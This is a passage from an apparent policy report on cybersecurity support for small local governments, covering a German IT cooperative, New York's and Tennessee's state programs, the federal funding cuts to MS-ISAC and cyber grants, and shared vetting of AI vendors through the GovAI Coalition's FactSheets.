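A town can ask for the latest independent security audit and read what it covered, which matters more than the certificate itself. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, lists a certificate for the cooperative that is valid until March 2028 (*V-PKI SubCA der Südwestfalen-IT*, 2025), but it covers only the service that issues digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity. A mayor who heard that the cooperative was "certified" might assume that somebody had checked the VPN. It would be better to ask directly whether everyone who logs in from outside needs a second proof of identity. That is a yes-or-no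 question, and in September 2023 the cooperative did not require this of everyone.

A town can learn more by asking when the cooperative last rebuilt the town's own records from a backup, and how many days it took, than by asking whether backups exist. The 700 intact backups showed that having them is not enough. The town could watch the next test and look up ten familiar addresses in the restored data.

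The town should also know what the provider owes it after an attack, including how soon it would be told, who decides which services return first and whether it would see the investigators' findings. Police and the cooperative agreed on a news blackout in the first days of the German attack, which was understandable but left members facing awkward questions from residents. Kommune21's *Wertvolle Lehren gezogen*, an August 2024 interview with Pinske, includes a promise of more transparency for member governments. The articles make the cooperative liable for damage that its governing bodies cause by doing their job badly, but members cover its deficits through the levy, so a member that won compensation would pay part of it itself.

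The option to leave is the weakest safeguard. A member of Südwestfalen-IT must give three years' notice, and the assembly has to confirm the departure. The former member then makes full compensation payments for three years and half payments for three more, which together equal four and a half years of average payments for a town of its population. It also contributes to staff pensions for 15 years. These terms protect the remaining members, who would otherwise have to pay for employees and equipment that the cooperative took on for everyone. In *Austritt einer Mitgliedsgemeinde aus dem Zweckverband* (2021), the Bavarian court VG Ansbach ruled that similar restrictions on leaving such an association interfere with local self-government but are justified. By comparison, a town that followed NACo's advice on contract length could drop a private vendor after a year or two.

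A member that cannot realistically leave the cooperative can still prepare to work without it for a while. Schmidt and colleagues' second interviewee, a councilor in a city of about 31,000, said the city wanted offline fallbacks for its most important processes. A smaller town could start by copying its resident list and unpaid bills each month to a drive it never connects to the cooperative's network.

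## State cyber assistance in New York and Tennessee

The German towns built their own shared provider, but in the United States a state can supply the specialists through a whole-of-state program, which extends the state's cyber tools and staff to local governments. New York runs a security tool on local governments' computers and watches for alerts. Tennessee helps local governments assess themselves, then uses federal grants to pay for tools and contractors.

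Officials from both states described their results to a House Homeland Security subcommittee on May 21, 2026. Tennessee's chief information officer reported a 19.2% rise in cybersecurity "maturity" (Darby, 2026). Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, reported that ransomware cases had fallen from 14 in 2023 to none in the first four months of 2026. Both were asking Congress to renew the federal grant program that pays for part of this work, so they had a strong incentive to choose their best numbers.

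### New York watches the computers

New York's main tool is endpoint detection and response (EDR). A small program on each endpoint, a computer such as a clerk's laptop or a town's server, records which programs start, which files they change and which outside addresses they contact. It sends this record to a central system that looks for behavior typical of an attack. Traditional antivirus software mostly compares files with a list of known threats, whereas EDR can also react when a trusted program suddenly starts encrypting a shared folder. It can then cut the computer off from the network before the attack spreads.

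In July 2022, New York announced $30 million to offer 57 counties free endpoint detection and response services, according to Route Fifty's *Counties get no-cost endpoint detection and response services* (2022). The state made the same offer to several cities, including Albany and Buffalo, and CrowdStrike supplied the product, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. In January 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul extended the offer to the two largest municipalities in each county outside New York City, according to Rundle's *New York State Plans to Give Some Cities Free Cyber Tools* (2024). The early offers therefore excluded most small towns.

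By May 2026 the service covered 102,806 county and local government computers. In one 30-day period in 2025 it found and fixed 1,178 incidents across New York governments, 40 of which needed human intervention. The state also runs a 24-hour operations center with 65 analysts. A small town could not staff such a center, since keeping even one analyst on duty day and night takes about five full-time employees.

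Ahern estimated that the shared services save local governments more than $19 million over three years. If all of that came from the endpoint service, it would be about $62 per computer per year, or roughly $1,200 a year for a town with 20 computers. Many towns could probably afford that, but finding someone to answer alerts overnight is much harder for them.

In 2024, a county employee interacted with a fraudulent government form, and a program that can let an intruder control a computer remotely ended up on a county machine. The service detected, contained and removed it in 37 minutes. A comparable intrusion at a county without the service took about 2,880 minutes to fix. That is exactly two days, so the figure is probably an estimate converted from days.

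A large difference is believable, because a monitored computer can trigger an alert before anyone in the office notices a problem. But the comparison covers only two counties, chosen by the state, and Ahern did not say how their staffing compared or how far each intruder had got. Darby told the same hearing that attackers can now move between systems in minutes or seconds, so the 37 minutes may not stay impressive.

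It is unclear how many local governments New York's operations center serves. The state's technology office reported 137 local subscribers, including nearly every county and some towns and villages, in testimony published by the New York State Assembly. In an award entry, the State of New York (2026) reported 34 state and local bodies as of June, apart from the state agencies it already supports, with many more joining. The smaller figure may cover only bodies that send the center their full activity logs, but neither document explains the difference.

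Either way, most small governments are not in the program. Ahern testified that New York has more than 20,000 bodies eligible for the federal grants, most of them small, rural or under-resourced. Even 137 is less than 1% of that total, although the 137 include counties with far more computers than a typical village.

New York is also using federal grant money to give more than 160 local bodies over 112,000 login tokens for multi-factor authentication, which Südwestfalen-IT's VPN lacked.

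### Fourteen attacks, then none

Since July 26, 2025, New York has required its municipalities and public authorities to report cybersecurity incidents to the state. *Reporting of cybersecurity incidents*, a section of state law published by the New York State Senate, gives them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has happened. Another section, *Notice and explanation of ransom payment*, requires a municipality that pays a ransom to notify the state within 24 hours and follow up in writing within 30 days. School districts must also report incidents, according to *New state reporting requirements on cybersecurity incidents in effect* (2025), a guide from the New York State School Boards Association.

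Each report must state whether the municipality wants help. Another section, *Cybersecurity incident reviews*, requires the state to acknowledge a request for help within 48 hours and give advice as soon as possible. The state must provide technical help only "to the extent practicable", and officials decide whose case comes first, so a village might not get help rebuilding its server.

The reporting deadlines are the same for a village with one clerk and a county with its own security team. A village can meet them at little cost once it knows something is wrong. It can also meet the law's annual staff training requirement, since the state provides the training free, according to StateScoop (2025). But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when somebody suspects an incident, and a village without monitoring may never suspect one.

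The state had received 202 mandatory reports by May 8, 2026. By then, its response team for local governments had handled 157 incidents that year, about three times the daily rate in 2025, when it handled 145 over the full year. Ahern attributed the growth to both more threats and better reporting, but the totals cannot show how much each contributed.

Total reports rose, but ransomware reports fell from 14 in 2023 to none in a later four-month period. Ahern called this "the strongest available evidence" that shared defense works. If attacks had continued independently at the 2023 rate, the state would have expected between four and five in four months, with just under a 1% chance of none. But a single break-in can cause many cases, as when one at a Texas contractor produced 23 victims in a morning. If several of New York's 14 cases had a common cause, four months without a case would be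 less surprising. Ahern did not give figures for 2024 and 2025, which would help show whether the decline was steady.

The change in reporting rules makes the comparison harder to interpret. Municipalities had no general duty to report in 2023, so mandatory reporting should have raised the count. That favors Ahern's argument, unless the state also changed what it counts. Under the law, a ransomware attack must include an attempt to extort a payment, according to FindLaw's *GMU § 995-a. Definitions*. If the endpoint tool stops an intruder before anyone demands money, the state may count the case in a different category. The tool would still have stopped an attack, but fewer ransomware reports would not mean that fewer criminals were trying.

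A nationwide lull in attacks does not seem to explain the decline. At the hearing, Samir Jain of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology cited an industry analysis that found a 65% rise in ransomware attacks on government agencies in 2025.

The endpoint service probably contributed to the decline, but how much is unknown. It would help most to know how many of the 14 victims in 2023 had the service. If most were small towns that lacked it then and still lacked it in 2026, the service cannot be the reason attacks on them stopped. The state may be able to answer this, but outsiders cannot easily check because the law exempts incident reports from public disclosure.

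### Tennessee's questionnaire

Tennessee's program starts with the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a free yearly self-assessment from the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC. The review drew 4,151 participants in 2024, 85% of them local, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025). Participants rate their own security practices on a seven-point scale:

| Score | Meaning |
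|---|---|
| 1 | Not performed |
| 2 | Informally performed |
| 3 | Documented policy |
| 4 | Partially documented standards or procedures |
| 5 | Implementation in process, or risk formally accepted |
| 6 | Tested and verified |
| 7 | Optimized |

According to the State of Tennessee's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR) Frequently Asked Questions*, the review takes four to eight hours, and ideally the people responsible for IT fill it in, whether employees or an outside vendor. In a town with no IT staff, the state encourages the town's leader to fill it in with the state's help. The recommended score on the review is 5.

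Only 22 Tennessee bodies completed the review in 2022. In February 2023 the state brought in the consulting firm Deloitte, which supplied 12 to 15 consultants, and set out to help about 1,500 local organizations. The team compiled a list of more than 3,000 contacts, sent out a spreadsheet explaining each question, held office hours and met with individual governments. That year, 361 bodies completed the review, according to *Tennessee's State-Local Cybersecurity Superheroes* (2024), an award entry by the State of Tennessee.

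Participants received a plan listing what to fix, with advice adjusted to their staff and budget. The town of Somerville, which has no dedicated IT resources, called the review "attainable". A county leader who did not work in IT was pleased that the plan left "no ambiguity" about next steps. The state picked these comments for its award entry, but they suggest that people with no technical training could use the results.

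Completing the review also made local governments eligible for federal cyber grants, and more than 680 Tennessee organizations have qualified. The grants came to about $21 million over four cycles. The assessment project had $13.5 million in federal pandemic relief money, or about $20,000 per qualifying organization. That seems like a lot to spend on helping people with a questionnaire, even one that comes with a repair plan, when the money could have paid for more repairs.

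The grants paid for endpoint protection on 89,684 computers and training for 21,236 local employees. They also bought firewalls, recovery systems and managed services for places without IT staff. Tennessee thus paid for the same kind of tool as New York on nearly as many computers, though it has little more than a third of New York's population. As in Texas, a town may be unable to judge its contractor's work, and a contractor that also fills in the review would be assessing its own work.

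### Why the slides show more than 19.2%

Darby told Congress that organizations that took part consistently over three years had improved by 19.2%. The slides attached to her testimony focus on 208 organizations that completed the review in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but they show larger increases:

| Function | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Rise from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | 3.12 | 3.42 | 3.83 | 22.8% |
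| Protect | 3.42 | 3.71 | 4.27 | 24.9% |
| Detect | 2.98 | 3.38 | 4.05 | 35.9% |
| Respond | 3.40 | 3.75 | 4.13 | 21.5% |
| Recover | 3.33 | 3.69 | 4.06 | 21.9% |
| Govern | – | – | 3.78 | New in 2025 |

The first five functions cover knowing what systems and risks an organization has, protecting those systems, noticing attacks, responding to them and restoring what was lost. Govern covers how the organization sets policy and assigns responsibility.

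Each of the five rose by more than Darby's figure of 19.2%, so any average of those increases would also be higher. Their simple average rose about 25%, from 3.25 to 4.07. Including Govern in the 2025 average lowers the increase only to about 24%. Govern would have to carry two-thirds of the weight in the 2025 score to lower the increase to 19.2%.

The state may have averaged each organization's own percentage change. If one town stays at 2 while another goes from 4 to 5, the average score rises 17%, from 3 to 3.5, but the average of the two towns' changes (0% and 25%) is 12.5%. Or the two sets of figures may describe different groups, since the slides label the scores "TN State average". According to a footnote, new questions may have lowered some scores in 2025, but that would affect the slides' percentages too. Darby's testimony does not explain the gap.

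The final scores matter more than the size of the percentage. Most were near 4, which means partially documented standards or procedures, and none reached the recommended 5. A town can move from 1 to 3 by writing a backup policy without making any backups, and it can reach 5 by formally accepting a risk and leaving it in place. The scale does not refer to testing until 6. A score of 4 would not have guaranteed Dzimiela's north Texas town the working copy of its files that it needed.

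Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the project. The Center for Internet Security's *2022 NCSR* reports that organizations returning to the review improved by 6% nationally in 2022, and its *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* (2024) reports a 4% improvement in 2023. Two years at those rates would add 8% to 12%, or roughly half of Tennessee's 19.2%. The national figures are only a rough substitute for a control group, because they come from earlier years and because nearly all the Tennessee bodies were new to the review and may have had easier improvements to make.

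The 208 organizations are also a select group, about 14% of the roughly 1,500 that the state set out to help and 58% of those that completed the first year. Organizations that fill in a long questionnaire three years in a row are probably more committed to security than those that drop out. However, tracking the same 208 prevents the average from rising simply because weaker participants left.

Self-assessment could distort the scores in either direction. A clerk who has spent two years on an action plan may want to see progress and score the town too high. Another may learn what a recovery plan is, realize the town never had one, and give a lower score than before. According to the state's award entry, its team "standardized answers", which should make towns easier to compare but could raise every score if the team became more generous. State law keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders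 cannot compare them with the towns' actual systems.

New York measured an outcome that matters but cannot show how much its service contributed to it. Tennessee's scores are much more closely tied to the state's own work, but better scores might not mean fewer attacks or quicker recoveries, and Tennessee did not give Congress a count of break-ins before and after the project.

Ahern told the hearing that the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review had been discontinued. The portal for submitting answers was due to close the next day, according to the State of Tennessee's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR)* page. Without a replacement, Tennessee will lose even this measure of progress.

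### The missing evaluation

Neither program appears to have a published independent evaluation. The closest is a New York audit that predates the endpoint service. In November 2021, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reported that the state's homeland security division could not assure that its cyber response team was achieving the desired outcomes or helping the right customers, according to NYPPL's *New York State needs to improve cybersecurity support to local governments* (2021).

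New York could answer part of that question with records it may already hold. Because the 2024 offer went to the two largest municipalities in each county, the state could compare incidents in the second-largest municipalities with those in the third-largest, which are often similar. It would have to exclude any municipality that got the service another way. It would also have to allow for the tool detecting attacks that a town without it would miss, so days of disruption would be a fairer measure than the number of alerts.

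### What moved to the state

Both states took over much of the technical judgment, but they left different amounts of daily work with local governments:

| Task | New York's endpoint service | Tennessee's review and grants |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the system is in use | Shared: the state looks for exposed systems | Local, with questions as a prompt |
| Getting information | State, through the tool | Local, with the state's help |
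| Judging it | State | State and its consultants |
| Checking it in operation | State, around the clock | Tools or contractors paid for by grants |
| Acting on findings | The service contains attacks, the town rebuilds | Local, with a plan and sometimes a grant |

Under the New York model, a town has less to do after it joins, but it must let the state monitor its computers. Many local governments seem willing to accept such monitoring. Warren Sponholtz, Florida's chief information officer, told the hearing that about 90% of 226 applicants for free tools bought by the state were willing to share their security data with it. Governments that aren't seeking free tools may be less willing.

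Tennessee's approach leaves the town in charge but requires more work from its staff, who have to complete the review, read the plan, apply for a grant and follow up. The clerk-treasurer in the Indiana town of 1,200 would spend four to eight hours, up to a full working day, before any repair begins.

### The same help for AI

Endpoint detection works for more than 100,000 computers because attacks look similar everywhere. A program that encrypts 5,000 files in a minute is almost certainly a problem, whether it runs in Buffalo or in a village. But spotting a bad water estimate takes knowledge of the particular house, which analysts in Albany do not have. The AI feature may also run on the vendor's servers, where the detection software on the clerk's laptop cannot record how it works.

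Tennessee's review would be easier to adapt. A state team could help each town list its AI systems, send the same questions to every vendor, and judge the answers once for all the towns that use the product. This would help with the first three oversight tasks. But the scoring would need to change, because a town could otherwise earn a 4 by writing an AI policy even if it never checked a water bill for errors.

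New York's reporting law is another model. It covers events that jeopardize the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of computers or the information on them, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Municipal Law Section 995-A*. The law is plainly about cybersecurity, though a lawyer might argue that inflated water estimates damage the integrity of billing data. A separate duty to report serious AI errors would let a state see when many towns had the same problem, but only after someone in each town had noticed it.

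The witnesses offered little help with this problem. Darby asked Congress to extend the grant program to AI-enabled systems and to help governments secure them. Jain warned that government chatbots could leak personal data and that AI-written software could contain security flaws. These concerns are sensible, but even a perfectly secure billing system can send incorrect bills.

A state could help check accuracy by pooling local results. In the water billing example, the vendor says that 5% of its estimates are off by more than 10%. A town that reads 20 meters by hand should expect to find one bad estimate if the claim is true and two if the real rate is 10%. That difference is too small for a manager to draw a conclusion from. If 50 towns each read 20 meters and send the results to the state, the state should expect about 50 bad estimates in 1,000 if the claim is true. A result near 100 would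 be strong evidence that it was wrong.

The state should also check each town separately, because the overall rate could hide a high rate of bad estimates in the town full of summer cabins. Six bad estimates out of 20 there would stand out, because the chance of six or more at the vendor's rate is about one in 3,000. The state would do the statistics, and the town would supply the readings and decide whether to turn the feature off. At ten minutes a meter, the readings would take a little over three hours, less time than Tennessee expects a town to spend on its questionnaire.

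## The loss of federal cyber support in 2025 and 2026

A state that did the statistics for 50 towns would have to fund that work every year. Federal grants helped pay for Tennessee's firewalls and New York's login tokens, but the last round of those grants opened in August 2025 and was about a third the size of the previous one. Weeks later, the federal government stopped funding MS-ISAC, an information-sharing service that state and local governments had used for free for about two decades.

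### How the two supports worked

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). For 21 years, it did so under an agreement with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that was worth $48.5 million a year by early 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported that October. Members received warnings about attacks on other members, could call a 24-hour operations center during an incident, and could use a filter that blocks known malicious websites. Some also had network sensors or endpoint protection. MS-ISAC therefore gathered and assessed much of the information for its members, who still had to act on it.

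Most local governments never joined MS-ISAC, even though membership was free. It had 18,574 members, including hospitals and library systems, on the day federal funding ended. The Census Bureau counts about 91,000 local governments, so only about one in five had signed up.

Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021 with about $1 billion to spend over four years. Only a state agency can apply, according to FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2025 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Fact Sheet* (2025). The state must pass at least 80% of the federal money to local governments, and 25% of the total must reach rural areas. If a town consents, the state can provide services instead of cash. "Rural" means an area with fewer than 50,000 people, according to *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Key Changes*, a page from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security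 Agency (CISA). A state could therefore meet the rural quota without helping any town as small as 3,000 people.

### From free to $1,495 a year

In February 2025, DHS cut about $1 million of MS-ISAC's funding, which effectively closed a group for election offices. It canceled another $10 million on March 6. CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* lists threat analysis, incident response and training among the work that lost funding.

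NACo's *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) calls the $10 million about half of MS-ISAC's budget, which does not fit a $48.5 million agreement. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources* more plausibly describes it as half of the remaining operating budget for the year. CIS filled the gap with about $1 million a month of its own money and introduced paid membership that June.

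In August, DHS barred governments from spending its cyber grants on MS-ISAC membership. In an earlier round, though, CISA had treated rising MS-ISAC membership as a measure of the grant program's success, and NACo's *DHS Announces New Funding Round* had told counties that local grant recipients had to belong. A North Dakota official told StateScoop that he had hoped to use the grant to buy a membership for the whole state.

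The agreement with DHS expired on September 30, 2025. The lowest membership fee, for bodies with budgets under $25 million, rose to $1,495 a year, about 0.3% of what the median government serving fewer than 5,000 people spends on operations. Most towns could probably afford this, but a clerk would have to persuade the council to start paying for warnings that perhaps nobody in the office knows how to use.

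### Who left

Cybersecurity Dive reported the membership figures again in June 2026. Counting each state as one member gives this breakdown:

| Members | September 30, 2025 | June 2026 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 | 23 | 41% |
| Local and other bodies | 18,518 | About 5,595 | 30% |
| Total | 18,574 | 5,618 | 30% |

About 2,700 of the remaining local members had joined individually. The other 2,895, more than half, belonged through 15 states that had bought memberships for all their localities, so their membership depended on the state's decision. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost what its technology agency called "a shared operating picture". Many local governments had waited to find out what their state would do before making their own decision.

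Cost was not the only barrier. The average state has about 1,800 local governments, so 15 average states would have roughly 27,000, and 2,895 is only 11% of that. These 15 states may have fewer local governments than average, and many special districts have few computers to protect. But even when its state has paid, a town still has to learn of the offer and enroll.

It is harder to tell whether the smallest governments left first. In June 2026, MS-ISAC had 1,592 members with annual budgets under $25 million, and 254 of them (16%) received free or discounted membership. If all 1,592 joined individually, they were about 59% of the members that did. No breakdown by budget from before the fees appears to be public, so nobody outside CIS can calculate what share of these members left. The category is also too broad to describe small towns, because its upper limit is 47 times the median small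 town's operating spending.

People close to the program disagreed about which governments would find it hardest to pay. Robert Beach, the technology chief of Cocoa, Florida, and a member of MS-ISAC's executive committee, expected that the governments needing the service most would be "the most hard-pressed to pay". John Matelski, NACo's chief information officer, said it "really isn't a big-versus-small issue", since larger counties have more money but also more demands on it. Beach's view seems more likely to hold for a town with no technical staff, because a large county that drops its membership still has people who can read public advisories.

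CIS's removal procedure may also push out small towns. Thousands of local bodies had neither paid nor canceled by spring 2026, and CIS began removing them, starting with those that used few of its services. That order makes sense for a nonprofit short of money, but a town with nobody to read the alerts is likely to use few services, so it could be among the first removed.

Membership could drop further when the first renewals come due. Organizations that joined before September 2025 got 18 months for the price of 12, so their renewals fall between December 2026 and February 2027. CIS had hoped that new state budgets in July would bring states back, but by November NACo counted 16 statewide memberships, one more than in June.

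### Redundant, or just too expensive

DHS argued that the work it stopped funding in March was redundant and no longer served its priorities. CISA said in a press release on the end of the agreement that it was moving to direct support that would "strengthen accountability". It pointed local governments to its own free services, including scans for weaknesses in internet-connected systems, phishing tests and regional advisers.

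Some of this overlaps with what MS-ISAC offered, but a CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had "nothing new" planned in the near future to replace what members were losing. Beach said that more than 90% of the state and local threat intelligence CISA distributed came from MS-ISAC. If he is right, the two services looked alike partly because CISA was passing on MS-ISAC's work.

Local governments' decisions to pay for the service or leave do not reliably show whether it was duplicative. John Gilligan, who runs CIS, called their willingness to pay "prima-facie evidence" that it was not, but by that reasoning the 70% who left would be evidence that it was. Some governments valued the service but could not afford it, and others had signed up when it was free and never used it.

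The clearest case against membership comes from Kentucky, which compared MS-ISAC with its own cybersecurity programs and concluded that joining "did not represent an effective return on investment". That is a reasonable judgment for a government with its own security staff, which would waste money by paying twice for the same alerts. The decision may have been wrong for Kentucky's small towns if they get little help from the state's programs, but it is unclear how much they get.

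### No measure of the damage

There seems to be no study of whether governments that left MS-ISAC suffered more attacks. The nearest thing to evidence is the data MS-ISAC collects from about 400,000 computers and other endpoints, nearly 1,100 network sensors and thousands of users of its website filter. All three sources had shrunk only slightly by June 2026, and Gilligan said the threat information was as good as before.

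These figures measure the network's health, not the safety of the members that left. The dips may have been small because most departing members had no sensors, or because CIS had only just begun to remove nonpaying members. MS-ISAC stops receiving a town's data when the town leaves, so a later attack there might never appear in its figures. CIS has cut staff and automated more work, and in September it started a cyber defense pilot with OpenAI, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026).

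A fair test would compare days of disruption in towns whose states kept a statewide membership with those in similar towns whose states dropped it. Without a steady national count of attacks, each state would have to collect the same figures.

### A smaller grant with a larger match

Federal cybersecurity grant funding for state and local governments fell 67%, from $279.9 million in fiscal year 2024 (FEMA, *DHS Announces $279.9 million in Grant Funding*, 2024) to $91.75 million in fiscal year 2025 (FEMA, *Fiscal Year 2025 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Key Changes*, 2025). Unlike the MS-ISAC cuts, this drop was mostly planned. Congress had fixed a total for four years, and FEMA's listing, *Fiscal Year 2025 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2025), described 2025 as "the final year of funding".

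The money also became harder to use. For most projects in the 2025 round, nonfederal sources had to cover 40% of the total cost, up from 30% the year before. A state can pay this match for its towns, but the North Dakota official told StateScoop that the increase had made participation untenable for many local governments.

The 80% share of the 2025 money reserved for local governments would have been about $800 each if split evenly, just over half of the lowest MS-ISAC fee. States instead pool it to buy tools for some of their towns, as Tennessee did, which is a better use of such small sums.

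The ban on spending grants on MS-ISAC loosened after most members had left. In June 2026, FEMA said that governments could use grants to buy individual services from membership groups but not to pay fees that bundled several services, according to StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services*. FEMA excluded bundles because it could not tell whether their prices were reasonable. But MS-ISAC's rules required a government to be a member before buying extra services, so a town could use a grant for the extras but not for the membership it needed to get them. CIS later announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that grants could pay for both.

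### Whether the grant program still exists

By early December 2026, the grant program had received no new money since the 2025 round. Its legal authority is less clear. According to the grant-search company OpenGrants, that authority lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress later revived it and then extended it to September 30, 2026, without adding money. The 2025 lapse explains why Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, wrote on September 1 that the program had expired a year earlier.

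Congress then passed another stopgap bill, which funds the federal government until December 11, according to NACo's *Congress passes short-term funding bill, keeping the federal government funded* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reports that the bill also extended a law on sharing cyber threat information. It is unclear whether the bill extended the grant program's authority too, but this matters little to a town because authority without an appropriation provides no money.

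In November 2025, the House passed the PILLAR Act, which would renew the program through 2033, but the Senate has not. The bill will die if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if it passed, the program's funding would depend on annual spending bills. State and local associations have asked the Senate for $300 million, and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has introduced a separate bill to give MS-ISAC $50 million a year. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pushing for renewal in November.

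Some older money is still reaching local governments. Wisconsin took applications for its 2024 grant funds until October 30, 2026, and waived the matching requirement for them, according to Wisconsin DET's *Cybersecurity Grants*. States have until August 2029 to spend the 2025 money. The federal government also still funds training. *Grant Helps Users Prepare for Cyber Events* (Hale, 2026) reports that a University of Texas at San Antonio center is receiving $7.6 million to help state and local governments prepare for attacks.

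### The duty that stays behind

Towns that no longer belong to MS-ISAC still have to satisfy people who expected them to be members. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2026 that cyber insurers consider such memberships, so a town that dropped out may struggle to find affordable coverage or collect on a claim. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would also still apply if the state stopped monitoring a village's computers.

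Requiring towns to assess AI systems could leave them in the same position. Suppose a state imposes this requirement on every town and pays a team to judge the vendors' evidence. If the legislature cuts the team three years later but keeps the requirement, the town in the water billing example still has to assess its billing software. The manager can list the system, ask the vendor questions and turn the feature off. But she is no better able to judge the vendor's answers than before the team existed, and may simply sign the form.

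AI reviews would, however, lose their value more slowly than cyber alerts. CIS still publishes some advisories for nonmembers, typically within 72 hours of emailing them to members, and releases some longer reports about two weeks late. St. Paul was attacked only three days after a federal warning about the Interlock gang, so a 72-hour delay can make an alert useless. A review of an AI billing feature would still be useful two weeks later, and the state could publish it for every town at almost no extra cost. If the funding ended, towns could keep using existing reviews until the vendor changed the product.

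Checks on the system in operation would not last in the same way, because somebody has to collect and compare the meter readings every year. A report from the last funded year cannot show that the feature has since become less accurate. A legislature could require the town to assess that evidence only while the state supplies it. This would spare towns a duty they could not perform, but it would also let the state end the checks by cutting the budget.

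## Shared vetting of AI vendors through coalitions and joint contracts

Local governments can share the work of reviewing vendors rather than wait for a state to pay for it. The main American attempt at this for AI is the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José, California, began in November 2023. According to the coalition's web page *Government AI Coalition*, companies were hesitant to answer when city staff asked about privacy and data use in their products. Staff at other agencies had the same problem. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting, and the group published its first templates in March 2024.

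### Members and money

The coalition grew quickly at first. It had more than 150 member agencies in March 2024, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) article co-written by a San José employee. In slides from August 2025, the GovAI Coalition (2025) counted more than 850. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reported a little over 900 by April 2026.

No breakdown of these members by population seems to be public. Even if all 900 were American local governments, they would be about 1% of the country's 91,000, and the true share is lower because the members include state, federal and foreign agencies. The board consists of San José, five other cities, a Colorado state department and an Oregon transit district. Each of the six cities has well over 100,000 residents.

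A town can use the templates without joining, but they are written for an office with several people. According to the coalition's starter slides, a new member should identify staff in cybersecurity, law, purchasing and technology leadership, plus a volunteer "AI Expert" who can learn on the job. One person may fill several of these roles, and a small town's clerk would have to.

San José's council voted in April 2026 to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. For now it operates under the Hopewell Fund, a nonprofit that acts as its fiscal sponsor, and it was looking for its first executive director in the months before its December summit, according to Industry Insider — California's *GovAI Coalition Looks to Fill New Top Leadership Spot*. The grant list Packard Foundation's *Hopewell Fund* shows $450,000 over three years for the coalition's core work and $118,000 for the move.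 (Macasero, in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*, gives the transition grant as $150,000.)

The core grant is $150,000 a year, roughly the cost of one specialist. That could pay for maintaining a set of templates, but not for testing hundreds of products. The coalition also plans to raise money from events, training and private-sector sponsorships. Vendors cannot serve on its procurement committee, but some sponsors could be companies whose products the members are vetting.

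### Reading a completed FactSheet

Vendors that join the coalition's registry pledge to "complete and maintain" an AI FactSheet for each system they intend to sell to governments, according to the GovAI Coalition sign-up form. They must describe the system's purpose, its training and test data, how they handle bias and how often they update the model. The questions include "What conditions does the model perform poorly under?" and "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" Copies of the FactSheet also circulate outside the coalition, including ICMA's *AI FactSheet* (2025) and Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet*, so any clerk can send one to a vendor.

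An early version of the form, GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, came with a completed example. The company in it is fictitious, but most of the technical answers come from IBM's FactSheet for a real program that classifies sounds in ten-second audio clips. Suppose a town were thinking of using this program to detect gunshots:

| Field | Answer | What the town can do with it |
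|---|---|---|
| Update procedure | Yearly, and a customer that refuses an update loses the system | A clerk can see that the town could not keep the version it had checked |
| Poor conditions | Noisy audio, or more than two kinds of sound at once | A clerk can see that a busy street is a bad place for it |
| Bias | The effect of having mostly voice and music in the training data "has not been evaluated" | A clerk can see that nobody has checked |
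| Independent study | Available on request | A clerk can request it, but an expert should read it |
| Performance | Three statistics | Needs an expert |
| Robustness | Results against a named type of attack | Needs an expert |

A careful clerk would also notice two odd answers. The vendor says it tested the system in "X,Y,Z conditions", which is a placeholder. Where the form calls for a way to report errors, the vendor describes a web portal that shows the system's "impact on transit performance", although the system is an audio classifier. Somebody seems to have copied the answer from a form for another product. The coalition published this form as an example to follow, so a real form could also have every box filled and still leave questions unanswered.

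The performance figures are harder to interpret. The program has an area under the curve of 0.968, which means that when it scores one clip that contains a given sound and one that does not, it scores the first higher about 97% of the time. But its mean average precision is only 0.357. This reflects the share of flagged clips that really contain the sound, averaged over strict and lenient settings and all types of sound.

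Both figures can be correct, because the area under the curve does not depend on how rare a sound is. Suppose that 20 clips out of 10,000 contain a gunshot. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a detector with an area of 0.968 that is set to catch 18 of the 20 will also flag about 900 clips without one. A clerk who saw only the 0.968 would expect an excellent detector, but most of its alerts to police would be false. The third statistic, a "d-prime" of 2.621, is the area under the curve converted to another scale, so it adds no information. An expert would recognize this, but a clerk might count it as a third piece of evidence.

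Real vendors' answers are often less technical than this, which can make them easier to use. In one form, which Kuehnert and colleagues quote without naming the product, the maker of an office chatbot reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%. A clerk can conclude that about one answer in five falls short by the vendor's own count and that the vendor is not satisfied with that, but she cannot tell which questions the vendor tested. None of the 39 forms in the study gave both detailed performance results and the method behind them. The coalition mainly reviews the forms for completeness, not accuracy.

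### Who fills in the second column

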